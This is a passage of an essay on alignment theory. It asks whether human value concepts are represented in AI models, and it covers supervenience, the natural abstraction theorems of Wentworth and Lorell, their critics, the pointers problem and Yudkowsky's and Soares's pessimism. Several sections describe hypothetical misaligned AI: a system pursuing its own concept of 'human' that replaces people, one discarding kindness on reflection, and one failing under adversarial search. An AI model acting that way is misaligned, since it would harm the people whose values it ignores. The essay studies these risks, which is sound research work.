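The theorem about agents has a similar gap. Yamin and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions over memories on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the agent falls short of the best possible performance by 0.001, a wrong action lowers its reward by 1, and we ignore the discounting of later rewards. If a near-optimal agent reaches the critical point at least half the time in each environment, the distance must be at least 0.996. If it may reach that point only once in 10,000 attempts, the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the agent does well in every environment, however rare, and a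 good average score can't establish that.

### The transitivity argument

Another route to the same conclusion avoids training altogether. Let B(x) be the full list of base facts about a situation x. The argument has two premises:

1. If B(x) = B(y), then V(x) = V(y). Values supervene on the base facts.
2. If M(x) = M(y), then B(x) = B(y). The base facts supervene on the state of a good enough model.

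Since supervenience is transitive, values supervene on the model's state. V is the right verdict on a situation, which may differ from the verdict a person gives. The argument is valid, and few philosophers would deny the first premise.

The second premise is false for any model that abstracts, because abstraction discards facts, and any real model is far from meeting it. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each storing 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, and reads a million tokens. Its activations hold less than 10¹³ bits. A glass of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, so the model could not record even one independent yes-or-no fact about each molecule.

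A model can predict well without learning the underlying facts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as the difference between predicting what happens next and capturing the mechanism that causes it.

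Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on moves in the board game Othello. When they trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal next moves. The model had kept enough information about the board for the prediction task it was trained on. These tests measure how a model generalises when it learns a new task, so the missing facts may still be in its activations. Even so, the tests show that accurate prediction is weak evidence for the second premise.

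The natural fix is to require the model to capture only the facts that are relevant to value. The model can then ignore individual water molecules, as long as it keeps facts such as whether Ana consented. But if the relevant facts are whatever facts make a difference to the verdict, then saying that the model captures them all is the same as saying that it has no merged pairs, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

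Someone could instead list the relevant facts independently, starting with consent, harm, intention and promises. We could then test the claim that the model captures them. But the first premise would become doubtful, because the list might omit something that values depend on, just as Model 2 stored no information about threats.

At most, a model that learns from text could capture everything that language can describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Jackson has defended a version of ethical supervenience with roughly this base. In his version, two situations that share every property descriptive words can pick out cannot differ in any way that evaluative words can express. One objection is that some ethical differences might depend on features that our language cannot describe. Even a model that captured every possible description could then miss those differences.

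The two premises also need to cover the same situations. The first is usually taken to hold in every possible world. If training supports the second only for familiar situations, the conclusion holds only for those.

### What predicting human text requires

The repaired premise depends on models keeping the facts relevant to value, and the argument from text gives some evidence that they do. Suppose that in one story a friend reads someone's diary aloud at a party, in another a husband hides an affair, and in a third an employee sells the firm's plans. The events have little in common physically, but similar things tend to follow: anger, a loss of trust, and perhaps a demand for an apology. A single latent for betrayal could replace separate rules for diaries, affairs and business plans, and it would also help the model predict what follows kinds of betrayal absent from its training data.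 Fairness and kindness affect what people write in a similar way, and it is hard to think of a simpler set of concepts that would predict so much of what people say to each other.

Models predict common social judgments very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models against 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviours are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. The ratings covered 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, each rated about 40 times on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each combination. Its estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance and were closer to the averages, overall, than any single participant's ratings. Three other models from 2025 each beat at least 96 per cent of the participants.

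The comparison slightly favours the models because they had to estimate the average rating, while participants gave their own. It is still good evidence against widespread merging, because a model can give two cases different ratings only if its internal states for them differ.

The same models tended to err in the same direction. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, but people rated it 6.43, probably because many thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while people rated it 4, perhaps because it is the least disruptive way to talk there.

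Errors are larger when an unusual case resembles a familiar one. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning greatly. The table shows two of these scenarios, with average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024. Negative ratings mean that the act was judged immoral.

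| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in | 1.22 | −3.28 |

The model's ratings barely responded to a difference that mattered a great deal to people. These are still not merged pairs, because the ratings did change slightly and the model's states almost certainly differed. The calculation about rare cases would lead us to expect such a small response. Stories in which someone cuts off an elder's beard are mostly about humiliation, so a model that ignores the stated purpose will rarely make worse predictions as a result. Newer and larger models may well handle these examples, but there will always be less familiar ones.

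### What people say and what they would endorse

All of this evidence concerns verdicts that people express. But people would take back some of what they say if they knew more or thought for longer, and many hopes for AI depend on the values they would then hold. In his proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, quoted in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an AI system should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown in certain other ways.

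Let V_said be the verdict people express and V_reflective the one they would endorse on reflection. Training on text can make I(V_said;X|M) small, but this does not limit I(V_reflective;X|M). Suppose everyone in a society calls two punishments fair, but would reject one if they understood what it does to prisoners' children. A model could represent the two punishments as the same and still predict every verdict people express.

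A defender of the embedding argument can reply that people also write about changing their minds. Text includes confessions, accounts of reform and moral arguments, and a model that predicts these must represent some of what leads people to change their verdicts. The defender has an even better reply for the molecular simulation, since someone could run it forward and see what the people concluded after years of discussion, provided that their present state and circumstances determine where reflection would lead them. The reply is weaker for a language model, which would have to extrapolate to a kind of reflection that its training text may never have contained.

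A commenter on *Alignment By Default* similarly distinguishes "human values" as people use the phrase from the values that an ideal philosopher would reach after a very long period of reflection. A model could learn the everyday concept from ordinary language, but the commenter thinks that concept would be a mess of contradictions. The commenter also doubts that anyone would recognise the philosopher's values, even after seeing ten examples of them.

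Even present-day opinions about what should happen differ from expectations about what will. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how observers would react to breaches of social norms, and how they should. People expected gossip but did not approve of it. Six language models predicted punishment in many cases where people expected observers to do nothing. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models tended to shift from gossip to verbal confrontation, whereas people still favoured restraint. The models had learned that people condemn these acts, but not how often people think observers should do nothing about them.

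*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI system with one form of query for what a person would say and another for what is true. This would help separate common factual errors from the facts, at least where the system can put what it represents into words. For values, someone would still have to decide whether a query about what is true is about a moral fact, a considered human judgment or something else.

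### Finding the embedding

Wentworth concedes in *Alignment By Default* that locating human values inside a model is harder than showing that they are there. He also admits that we do not know what type of thing to look for. Values might be a score for each outcome, a set of rules or something with a different structure, and researchers might not recognise them even when looking at them.

The theorems about agents leave this problem open. *Math for AI safety* notes that an earlier result of the same kind, which extracts a causal model from an agent's choices, does not establish whether or how the agent represents that model internally. The recovered model also has to use some set of variables, and two models that make identical predictions might divide the world into quite different concepts. Wentworth nevertheless expects human values to have a simple embedding in neural networks, because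 he thinks different learners tend to arrive at the same abstractions. That convergence does not follow from predictive accuracy alone.

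## The view that humans and AI systems converge on the same abstractions

W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that quite different concepts can produce identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) observe in *Natural Latents* that this problem seems less severe in practice than it could be. People learn each other's words from a handful of examples, and researchers have found what look like familiar human concepts inside neural networks.

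One explanation is that the structure of the world makes some summaries much more useful than others, so different learners learn roughly the same ones. If value concepts are among these summaries, or depend only on them, they supervene on the latents of any model that has learned those summaries.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divided this idea into three claims:

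1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold all the information that is relevant far away from it.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries and use them.

He regards the first two as empirical. The third is more mathematical, although he expects experiments to help researchers work out which theorems to prove.

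His standard example, from *Alignment By Default*, is a tree. Someone standing across a field can learn almost nothing about the positions of the tree's individual molecules, because random motion in the air swamps each molecule's effect on the light and air in between. They can still see the tree's height and the spread of its branches. The concept "tree" includes this kind of information and leaves out the rest. Details can also be lost over time or over a long chain of causes.

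This would explain why networks learn such concepts. A simulation of every molecule in a forest does not need the concept "tree", because it tracks every detail over time. A neural network has far too little capacity for that, so it does better by tracking a summary. Wentworth points to networks that were trained only to predict, yet contain a single neuron or direction that responds to trees.

In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, he also argued for this view from the way children learn words. There are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort images of a million bits into apples and non-apples. A child with no prior leaning towards any of them would need an astronomical number of examples, but children need only one or two. They must therefore divide the world into likely concepts before they hear the words. This is good evidence that people share abstractions with each other, but weaker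 evidence that AI systems share them, because children have similar brains as well as similar surroundings.

In the same interview, Wentworth conceded that good performance alone does not force a system to use natural abstractions. A system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, and still behave perfectly. He expects learners to avoid this because training tends to select strategies that keep working when the data or the system's own parameters change slightly. That claim about training is plausible but unproven.

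### When one agent's latent is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell proved a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, whose latents may be completely different. Alice can represent a person and Bob an AI model. Each has a probabilistic model of the same surroundings, with a latent A in Alice's model and a latent B in Bob's. Both agents predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle.

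The theorem assumes that the agents agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about anything else. It also uses two conditions on latents.

A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent once we know its value. For Bob's latent, this means that for every value b:

P(X₁, X₂ | b) = P(X₁ | b) × P(X₂ | b)

Any information X₁ contains about X₂ must then already be in B. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second set by looking at the first.

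A latent is redundant if each observable is enough to recover it. For Alice's latent, there must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of the bicycle is redundant in this sense if it can be determined from either patch of the photograph alone. A natural latent is a latent variable that both mediates and is redundant.

The first theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. To see why, suppose that B mediates and A is redundant, and fix some value b of Bob's latent. Given b, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, because both are A. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. If each could be "red" or "blue" given b, then sometimes one would be red and the other blue. Every value of B therefore fixes a single value of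 A, which means that there is a function h such that:

A = h(B)

This means that Alice's latent supervenes on any mediating latent that Bob uses. The proof allows exceptions with probability zero and covers only the distribution that the agents share, so it establishes something very close to weak supervenience.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse, that natural latents are the only mediating latents guaranteed to be a function of every other mediating latent. Suppose Alice wants this guarantee for her mediating latent without knowing which one Bob uses. Bob might use a copy of X₁, which mediates trivially because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone. Bob might instead use a copy of X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ alone. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition, so Alice's latent must be natural.

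If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two latents differ only in how they label the same distinctions. But natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observable alone and accounts for everything the observables have in common.

Real cases are rarely exact, so the theorem also comes in an approximate form. Let ε₁ be the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who sees only X₁, and ε₂ the same for X₂. Let ε_m be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once B is known. Then:

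H(A | B) ≤ ε_m + ε₁ + ε₂

If all three errors are small, Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

### Temperature and coin flips

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to an ideal natural latent. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. For an ideal gas, someone who knew the speeds of all N molecules could estimate the temperature with a relative error of about √(2/(3N)), which here is about five parts in a billion, or less than two millionths of a degree at room temperature. Estimates from two separate cubic millimetres would therefore agree to the nearest thousandth of a degree almost every time, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because collisions scramble the molecules' motions so thoroughly that someone who already knew the temperature could learn almost nothing about one region from the details of a distant one.

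Wentworth and Lorell work out a second example. Carol has a coin and regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_m = 0. The first batch determines its own majority result, so ε₁ = 0. The second batch usually, but not always, has the same majority, and ε₂ comes to 0.058 bits.

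Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These coins make up 6 per cent of the possibilities, and the majority result for each has about one bit of uncertainty. By the formula above, the bias determines the majority result to within 0.058 bits. The paper's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives 0.12 bits.

The majority result is not a natural latent. A coin that came up heads 510 times and one that came up heads 990 times have the same majority result, but they justify very different predictions about the next batch. The majority result is still approximately a function of the bias, because the first theorem requires only redundancy. This weaker requirement is useful for value concepts, which often seem too coarse to explain everything that two observations have in common.

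### Two witnesses to an act

Suppose two people on opposite sides of a street see a man do something to a dog, and each writes an account. X₁ and X₂ are the accounts, and V is whether the act was cruel. Suppose also that half of such acts are cruel, so there is one bit of uncertainty about V before anyone reads an account.

Cruelty does not mediate between the accounts, because even if we know that the act was cruel, a mention of rain and a red collar in the first account makes the same details more likely in the second. Bob's latent must mediate, so it includes the rain, the collar, the kick and anything else the accounts share. If each account alone settles whether the act was cruel, Bob's latent determines V, even if he has never used the word "cruel".

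The result is weaker when the accounts are imperfect. The table covers the case where Bob's latent mediates perfectly and both accounts are equally reliable. The last column uses the earlier rule that the error rate is at most half the number of bits.

| How often one account gives the right verdict | Bits of uncertainty it leaves | Most that Bob's latent can leave | Highest error rate from Bob's latent |
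|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.162 | 8.1% |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.573 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.938 | 47% |

These are worst cases, and a real model might do far better. But the theorem guarantees almost nothing when the accounts are right 90 per cent of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping observations to get better bounds. For example, a thousand die rolls work better as two batches of 500 than as a thousand separate observables. Grouping witnesses can also help. If five witnesses are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99.1 per cent of the time. Two groups of five would therefore lower the highest error rate from 47 to about 7 per cent. Grouping does not help if the same thing misleads everyone, such as a game that looks cruel to anyone who does not know the dog.

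### Public, private and contested concepts

The guarantee covers only what each observation reveals by itself. Suppose one witness knows whether Ben promised to keep a secret, and another knows whether he told it. Together they can work out whether he betrayed someone, but neither can alone. If promising and telling are statistically independent, a latent that contains no information mediates perfectly between the two accounts, so the theorem does not guarantee that Bob represents betrayal.

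Fairness can fail in the same way, since nobody can judge whether a cake was divided fairly by looking at one slice. Similarly, nobody can tell from one object on a bedroom floor that there are three. But the concept may be redundant if we choose larger observables, such as two photographs of the whole floor or two friends who each heard the whole story of Ben's secret.

If Ana's consent is only a private willingness, two bystanders may both be unable to detect it, but if she has to communicate it, anyone who heard the conversation could tell. The theorem therefore supports supervenience more strongly for consent as communication than for consent as willingness. Later events can still reveal a private state. For example, what Ana tells a friend that evening or whether she calls the police the next day may show that she was unwilling.

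A contested concept may be several concepts under one name. One witness might call any infliction of needless pain cruel, while the other reserves the word for people who enjoy inflicting it. If both accounts describe the pain and the man's expression in enough detail, each concept is redundant, and both supervene on Bob's latent. The theorem does not establish which is the right concept of cruelty, or that either is better than an artificial concept such as "cruel or done on a Tuesday", which is also redundant if both accounts give the date.

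The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which is most likely to fail for rare cases. If Bob barely distinguishes shaving from shaming, like the model that rated the scenarios about the elder's beard, he and Alice do not agree on the observables. The theorem then does not apply to that distinction, which is one of those we most want it to cover.

### Objections to the theory and Wentworth's replies

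In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, with full proofs of two of his earlier theorems. Several of their objections are relevant to value concepts.

The most serious objection is that the theorems concern what information a system has, not how the system encodes it. One example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse, so it raises the same difficulty as encryption. The objection still applies to the 2025 theorem. Bob may use either a copy of X₁ or a scrambled copy as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, but in the second no one could compute that function in practice.

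Wentworth replied that he totally agreed with this objection and had spent the past month working on it. He and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still face the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents. Their theorem addresses whether Bob's state determines the value, but not how easily anyone can read the value from that state.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. For example, two particles might always be on the same side of a line, though which side varies. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But we could also describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the distance does not, so the side is no longer redundant.

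Wentworth answered that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because things interact directly only with what is near them, so it would make no sense to use variables that mix the states of distant regions. One critic replied that physicists often use centres of mass, which combine many particles at once. Wentworth's answer seems good for gases and trees, but it is less helpful for values, because locality does not settle whether we should compare two witnesses, two moments in Ana's week or two societies. A concept such as betrayal can pass the test on one division and fail on another.

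Another objection concerned the telephone theorem, one of Wentworth's earlier results. Under this theorem, only information that is conserved almost perfectly survives a very long chain of causes, in the limit. The critics pointed out that useful abstractions operate at limited distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later added that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this objection, since it applies to any two observables and its errors are measured in bits.

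They also noted that no theorem showed that the summaries were small, and Wentworth admitted that he had been overexcited when he wrote as if one existed. Finally, they worried that there had been no major experiments two years after he announced a plan to run them. He replied that he had done some simple checks on small image networks, but that without the details he had yet to work out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

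The 2025 paper shows what follows if an agent uses a natural latent, but not that agents will use one, so it does not prove the convergence claim either. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that agents will. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, so a system that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. They also cite measured similarities between neural networks as evidence that convergence is common in practice.

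### The inputs to values and values themselves

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He compared values to the branching patterns of trees. "Tree" is a natural abstraction, and the information it summarises divides roughly into parts, one of which is the branching pattern. "Human" is also a natural abstraction, and he expected values to be one part of the information it summarises. He argued that the haphazard way evolution assembled human values is no objection, because evolution assembled trees in the same way.

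He later said that the post had communicated his view poorly. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He explained that the 70 per cent estimate had been for this claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and raised it to at least 85 per cent. He is agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction. His main reason for doubt is that values differ widely between distant cultures.

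The claim about inputs is weaker, but it may be enough for supervenience. If every input to a verdict is a function of a model's latents, and the verdict is a function of those inputs, then the verdict supervenes on the latents. This could hold even if no other species would combine the inputs as people do. Liberty, for instance, might be an input that many kinds of mind could recognise, even though people disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. But the list of inputs has to be complete, and Wentworth's estimate is only about whether the inputs are natural.

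If only the inputs are natural, the readout would be the difficult part. The structure of the world wouldn't particularly favor the human way of combining those inputs, so a learner would have to learn it from people.

A commenter who discussed this with Wentworth distinguished two readings of the claim that human values are a natural abstraction. On the first, human values are like a sphere, a shape that almost any civilisation would come to think about. On the second, they are like the exact shape of a human body, which most aliens would never think of on their own but would soon need a shorthand for if they dealt with humans.

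The commenter thinks the first reading is false and the second is probably mostly true. Human minds are messy, and there may be several valid answers to what a given person values, and several valid ways to combine different people's answers. But if people use the word "values" consistently enough, there may be one concept, or a short list of them, for a newcomer to learn. The second reading is the relevant one for language models because they learn from human writing. It would not support the same conclusion about a system that learned only from weather measurements, for example.

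AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety, took a similar position in 2024. It argues that particular conceptions of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, are unlikely to be natural abstractions, but that some parts of human values and some of their inputs plausibly are. It adds that an AI system should be able to learn a natural abstraction it lacks from little data. If that is right, a few examples could be enough to separate two concepts that a present-day model merges, provided that the distinction between them is natural.

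### Is goodness natural or only convergent?

Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than "human values" as a whole, though he is not very confident. Even those two concepts might be natural abstractions only in an environment made up mainly of human minds.

The mathematics has so far rarely been applied to such concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, observes that Wentworth and Lorell usually discuss gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes a fixed set of examples for testing the theory, from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. Latents for the more abstract examples have yet to be constructed.

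Readers of the post suggested adding honesty, and their discussion shows why that would be difficult. An ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call the person who sets it dishonest, perhaps because setting a trap is not communication. An ambush in war also deceives the enemy, yet it seems different from waving a white flag and then attacking. One commenter proposed that the word "dishonest" already includes a judgment that the behaviour is bad. People who think an ambush is justified would then hesitate to call it dishonest, even if it meets every other condition. If so, two witnesses could agree on all the non-evaluative facts about an ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest, so honesty would be redundant only given a shared view of when deception is justified.

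Even where people and models seem to share a concept, the reason may not be the one Wentworth proposes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another 2026 post, compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. It argues that learners facing similar data and pressures will often arrive at similar abstractions, but that a change in design or training can undo the similarity. Sharks and dolphins both have spines, whereas squid hunt in the same water but have no spine and look quite different.

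The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier agrees with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make it classify an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions. An attacker could get one of these classifiers to mistake a cloud for a mountain only through changes that people could also recognise, such as adding a dark outline and turning the white of the cloud into snow. The human-like concept appeared only when the design included a suitable constraint.

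Humans and AI systems might also converge on a concept of goodness. The researcher davidad argues in *Dialogue* (2026) that leading language models grasped a natural abstraction of goodness between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas earlier models had only mirrored human values. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* allows that a model such as Claude Opus 3 may be genuinely good, but warns that its concept of goodness might match the human one in most situations and differ from it under strong optimisation.

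The classifiers' errors are not counterexamples to supervenience. When a network labels an apple as a toaster, its readout has failed, but its state may still differ from the state a real toaster would produce. The errors give more reason to doubt that a readout which works in ordinary cases will keep working when someone, or the system itself, searches for cases that score highly on it.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether different kinds of agent would converge on a concept of goodness. One guessed that they would not reliably do so, but allowed that goodness might be a natural abstraction for predicting humans. Another pointed to evolutionary psychology, which traces moral instincts to life in large groups of mostly unrelated primates. On that account, human cultures would converge on "good", but intelligent creatures with the social structure of ants might not. A third replied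 that instincts are different from concepts, since people have concepts of selfishness and altruism although they are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic. A language model could likewise learn what people mean by "good" from their writing without sharing the instincts that led them to form the concept.

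## The view that a capable model may lack the distinctions values need

A language model that learns "good" from human writing does so because it has to predict people. But capable AI systems also predict weather, chemistry and markets, and other concepts may work better than human ones for those tasks. Some researchers therefore expect that a system could lose distinctions people care about because it predicts so well.

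### The pointers problem

Wentworth, who defends natural abstractions, also described how a model could lack what human values need. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI system that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures do not show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, they probably come from news broadcasts, and the system may conclude that people object to mass killing only when it makes the news.

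The person wanted the genocide not to happen, whether or not they would ever hear of it, so their values concern the actual world rather than their estimate of it. Those values are about things like people, trees and happiness, which are latent variables in a human model of the world. They are not about the world's complete physical state, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

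Let Z stand for the latents in Ana's model, including whether a friend who went missing ten years ago is alive and happy. What Ana values is U(Z), but she can act only on her expectation of it, given her observations O:

E[U(Z) | O]

Her choices reveal something about this expectation. They reveal nothing about how much she values the happiness of people whom her choices never affect.

The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to Z, and what "correspond" should mean. Some latents seem to have counterparts, such as trees, which form a repeating pattern that even an alien could recognise and use. Others have none. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variable they care about.

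Whether ghosts produce a merged pair depends on which situations we compare. No two actual houses differ only in how happy their ghosts are, so leaving ghosts out of a model does not merge any actual situations that differ in value. But if we include every situation Ana can conceive of, a house with contented ghosts is better than an otherwise identical house with tormented ghosts, and a model with only physical variables gives both the same state. Strong supervenience then fails, although weak supervenience may still hold. This matters little for ghosts themselves, but it would be a serious problem if happiness, consent or personhood, like ghosts and unlike trees, turned out to correspond to nothing in a capable model.

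### Why a better predictor may drop a variable

A concept can also refer to something real and still become useless for prediction. Suppose Ben promises to attend half of his appointments. He turns up to 90 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the rest. For someone with no other information, learning whether he promised removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about whether he will turn up.

Now suppose a model receives the position of Ben's phone. Ten minutes before the appointment, the phone is either a street away or in another town. This settles whether he will arrive, so knowing about his promise doesn't improve the prediction. Training on this task therefore doesn't reward representing promises, and a model with limited capacity will perform better if it uses that capacity for something else.

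The phone's position does not show whether Ben had promised to come. His phone might be in the same distant town on two evenings, though he had promised to come on only one of them. His absence breaks a promise on that evening but is merely disappointing on the other. If the model encodes the two evenings identically, they are a merged pair. In the earlier calculation, merging cases added little prediction error because the cases were rare, but this merger adds none, however common the cases are.

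A commenter on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) claims more generally that any model with much less prediction error than the human way of modelling the world must use a very different ontology. The commenter gives the example of a four-year-old who thinks that governments do Bad things because they contain too many Evil people, who should be replaced with Good people. An adult can understand this theory and still think it has nothing to do with how governments work. The commenter expects adult human concepts to look similarly mistaken from within a much better model.

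A different ontology alone does not produce a merger, however. Another commenter compares the vague disease categories of the 19th century with a detailed model of the body and the immune system. The detailed model explains the symptoms, so it also determines which disease a doctor of the time would have diagnosed. The old diagnoses supervene on the new model even if it has no variable for any of them. The phone's position, by contrast, leaves out something that the concept of a promise records. The case for mergers therefore depends on models discarding information as well as refining it, and every model with limited capacity discards some.

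### Yudkowsky's argument from alien ontologies

Wentworth wrote his post to find the smallest difference in assumptions that would explain why he is so much less pessimistic about AI than Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter most. Wentworth cites a passage in which Yudkowsky calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that whatever goes on inside GPT-3 would probably not translate into comprehensible human thinking.

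Wentworth then considers what would follow if a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI system's internal terms were too long to fit inside the system. Developers could not give the system human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because nothing in it would faithfully represent what the instructions meant. If it had the goal of keeping humans around, the goal would involve its own concept of a human, and it might replace us with something that satisfied that concept but needed fewer resources. Researchers who examined its internal states would find only loose correlations with human concepts. Once the system had enough power to change the world greatly, it would bring about situations in which its concepts and ours applied to different things.

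He calls this version oversimplified and thinks it more realistic to expect a long but possible translation, which developers would need great precision to instil. He thinks a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable if natural abstraction failed this badly, but gives Yudkowsky only about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right about it.

One reader asked how a system could talk to people and reason about them without using their ontology. Wentworth answered with a toy model, an AI system that represents the whole world as quantum fields. The system contains simulations of people, so human concepts are embedded in it somewhere, but it does not use them to reason. To answer a question, it simulates the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker could make, then emits the sounds that lead to the outcome it is optimising for. Giving it a human goal would require specifying that goal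 in terms of quantum fields.

This example supports the case for mergers less than it first appears to, because a complete quantum simulation, like Wentworth's molecular simulation, has no merged pairs and lacks only a simple readout. A real system would not have the computing power to run such a simulation and would have to compress its model of the world, so whether it had merged pairs would depend on what the compression left out.

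Yudkowsky's comment under the post was more qualified than the passage Wentworth cited. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern possible actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. One example he gives is "easy to understand", since nothing in the environment is easy in itself. A system with nothing like effort might instead have categories for how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem. He considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter supports this by pointing out that many of people's ultimate goals involve their own experiences, such as delight or pain, and that people want some control over their futures. A robot that only minimises the amount of blue in the universe has a much less reflective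 goal.

But a concept that is reflective for Ana need not be reflective for a system that models her. "Easy for Ana to understand" describes Ana's mind, which is part of the system's environment. One commenter expects that people could learn what an alien species finds easy, or considers ethical, without using the mental processes they use to reflect on themselves. Wentworth later agreed that an AI system would not use "easy to understand" in its own reasoning as people do, but he similarly thought it might well have a concept of what humans find easy. This seems right, so Yudkowsky's point counts against shared concepts more than against supervenience.

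Several commenters also doubted that Wentworth had identified the main disagreement. One who used to work at MIRI remembered Yudkowsky as the more optimistic of the two about matching an AI system's concepts to human ones. Another expected Yudkowsky to agree that a smart AI system would understand human values, and to think the difficulty lies in making it care about them. Yudkowsky's comment partly supports this, since he guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether training can robustly point a system at any intended goal. If it can't, a system could represent all the distinctions that human values need and still not act on those values.

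### Kindness as an accident of evolution

A non-human ontology is more likely to lack human values if those values arose by accident. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that human kindness did. He is responding to people who hope that training an AI system among other agents will tend to produce compassion. They can point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, presumably because people who visibly care about others make better allies.

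Soares accepts that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making it easier to form alliances. But a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily inspect, might have had the same effect. Even creatures that adopt some of each other's goals could differ in many details, such as how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. He attributes humans' particular combination to their ancestral environment and the way their brains work, with slow neurons and a limited supply of calories.

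He also suggests that empathy depends on a quirk of human design. People may model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain easily causes them pain too. An AI system that represented people and itself in different formats would be much less likely to develop this response. Even a system that acquired some kindness might lose it on reflection. For example, it might be kind only when a smiling human was in front of its camera. It could resolve this inconsistency by extending its kindness to people it cannot see or by discarding the kindness.

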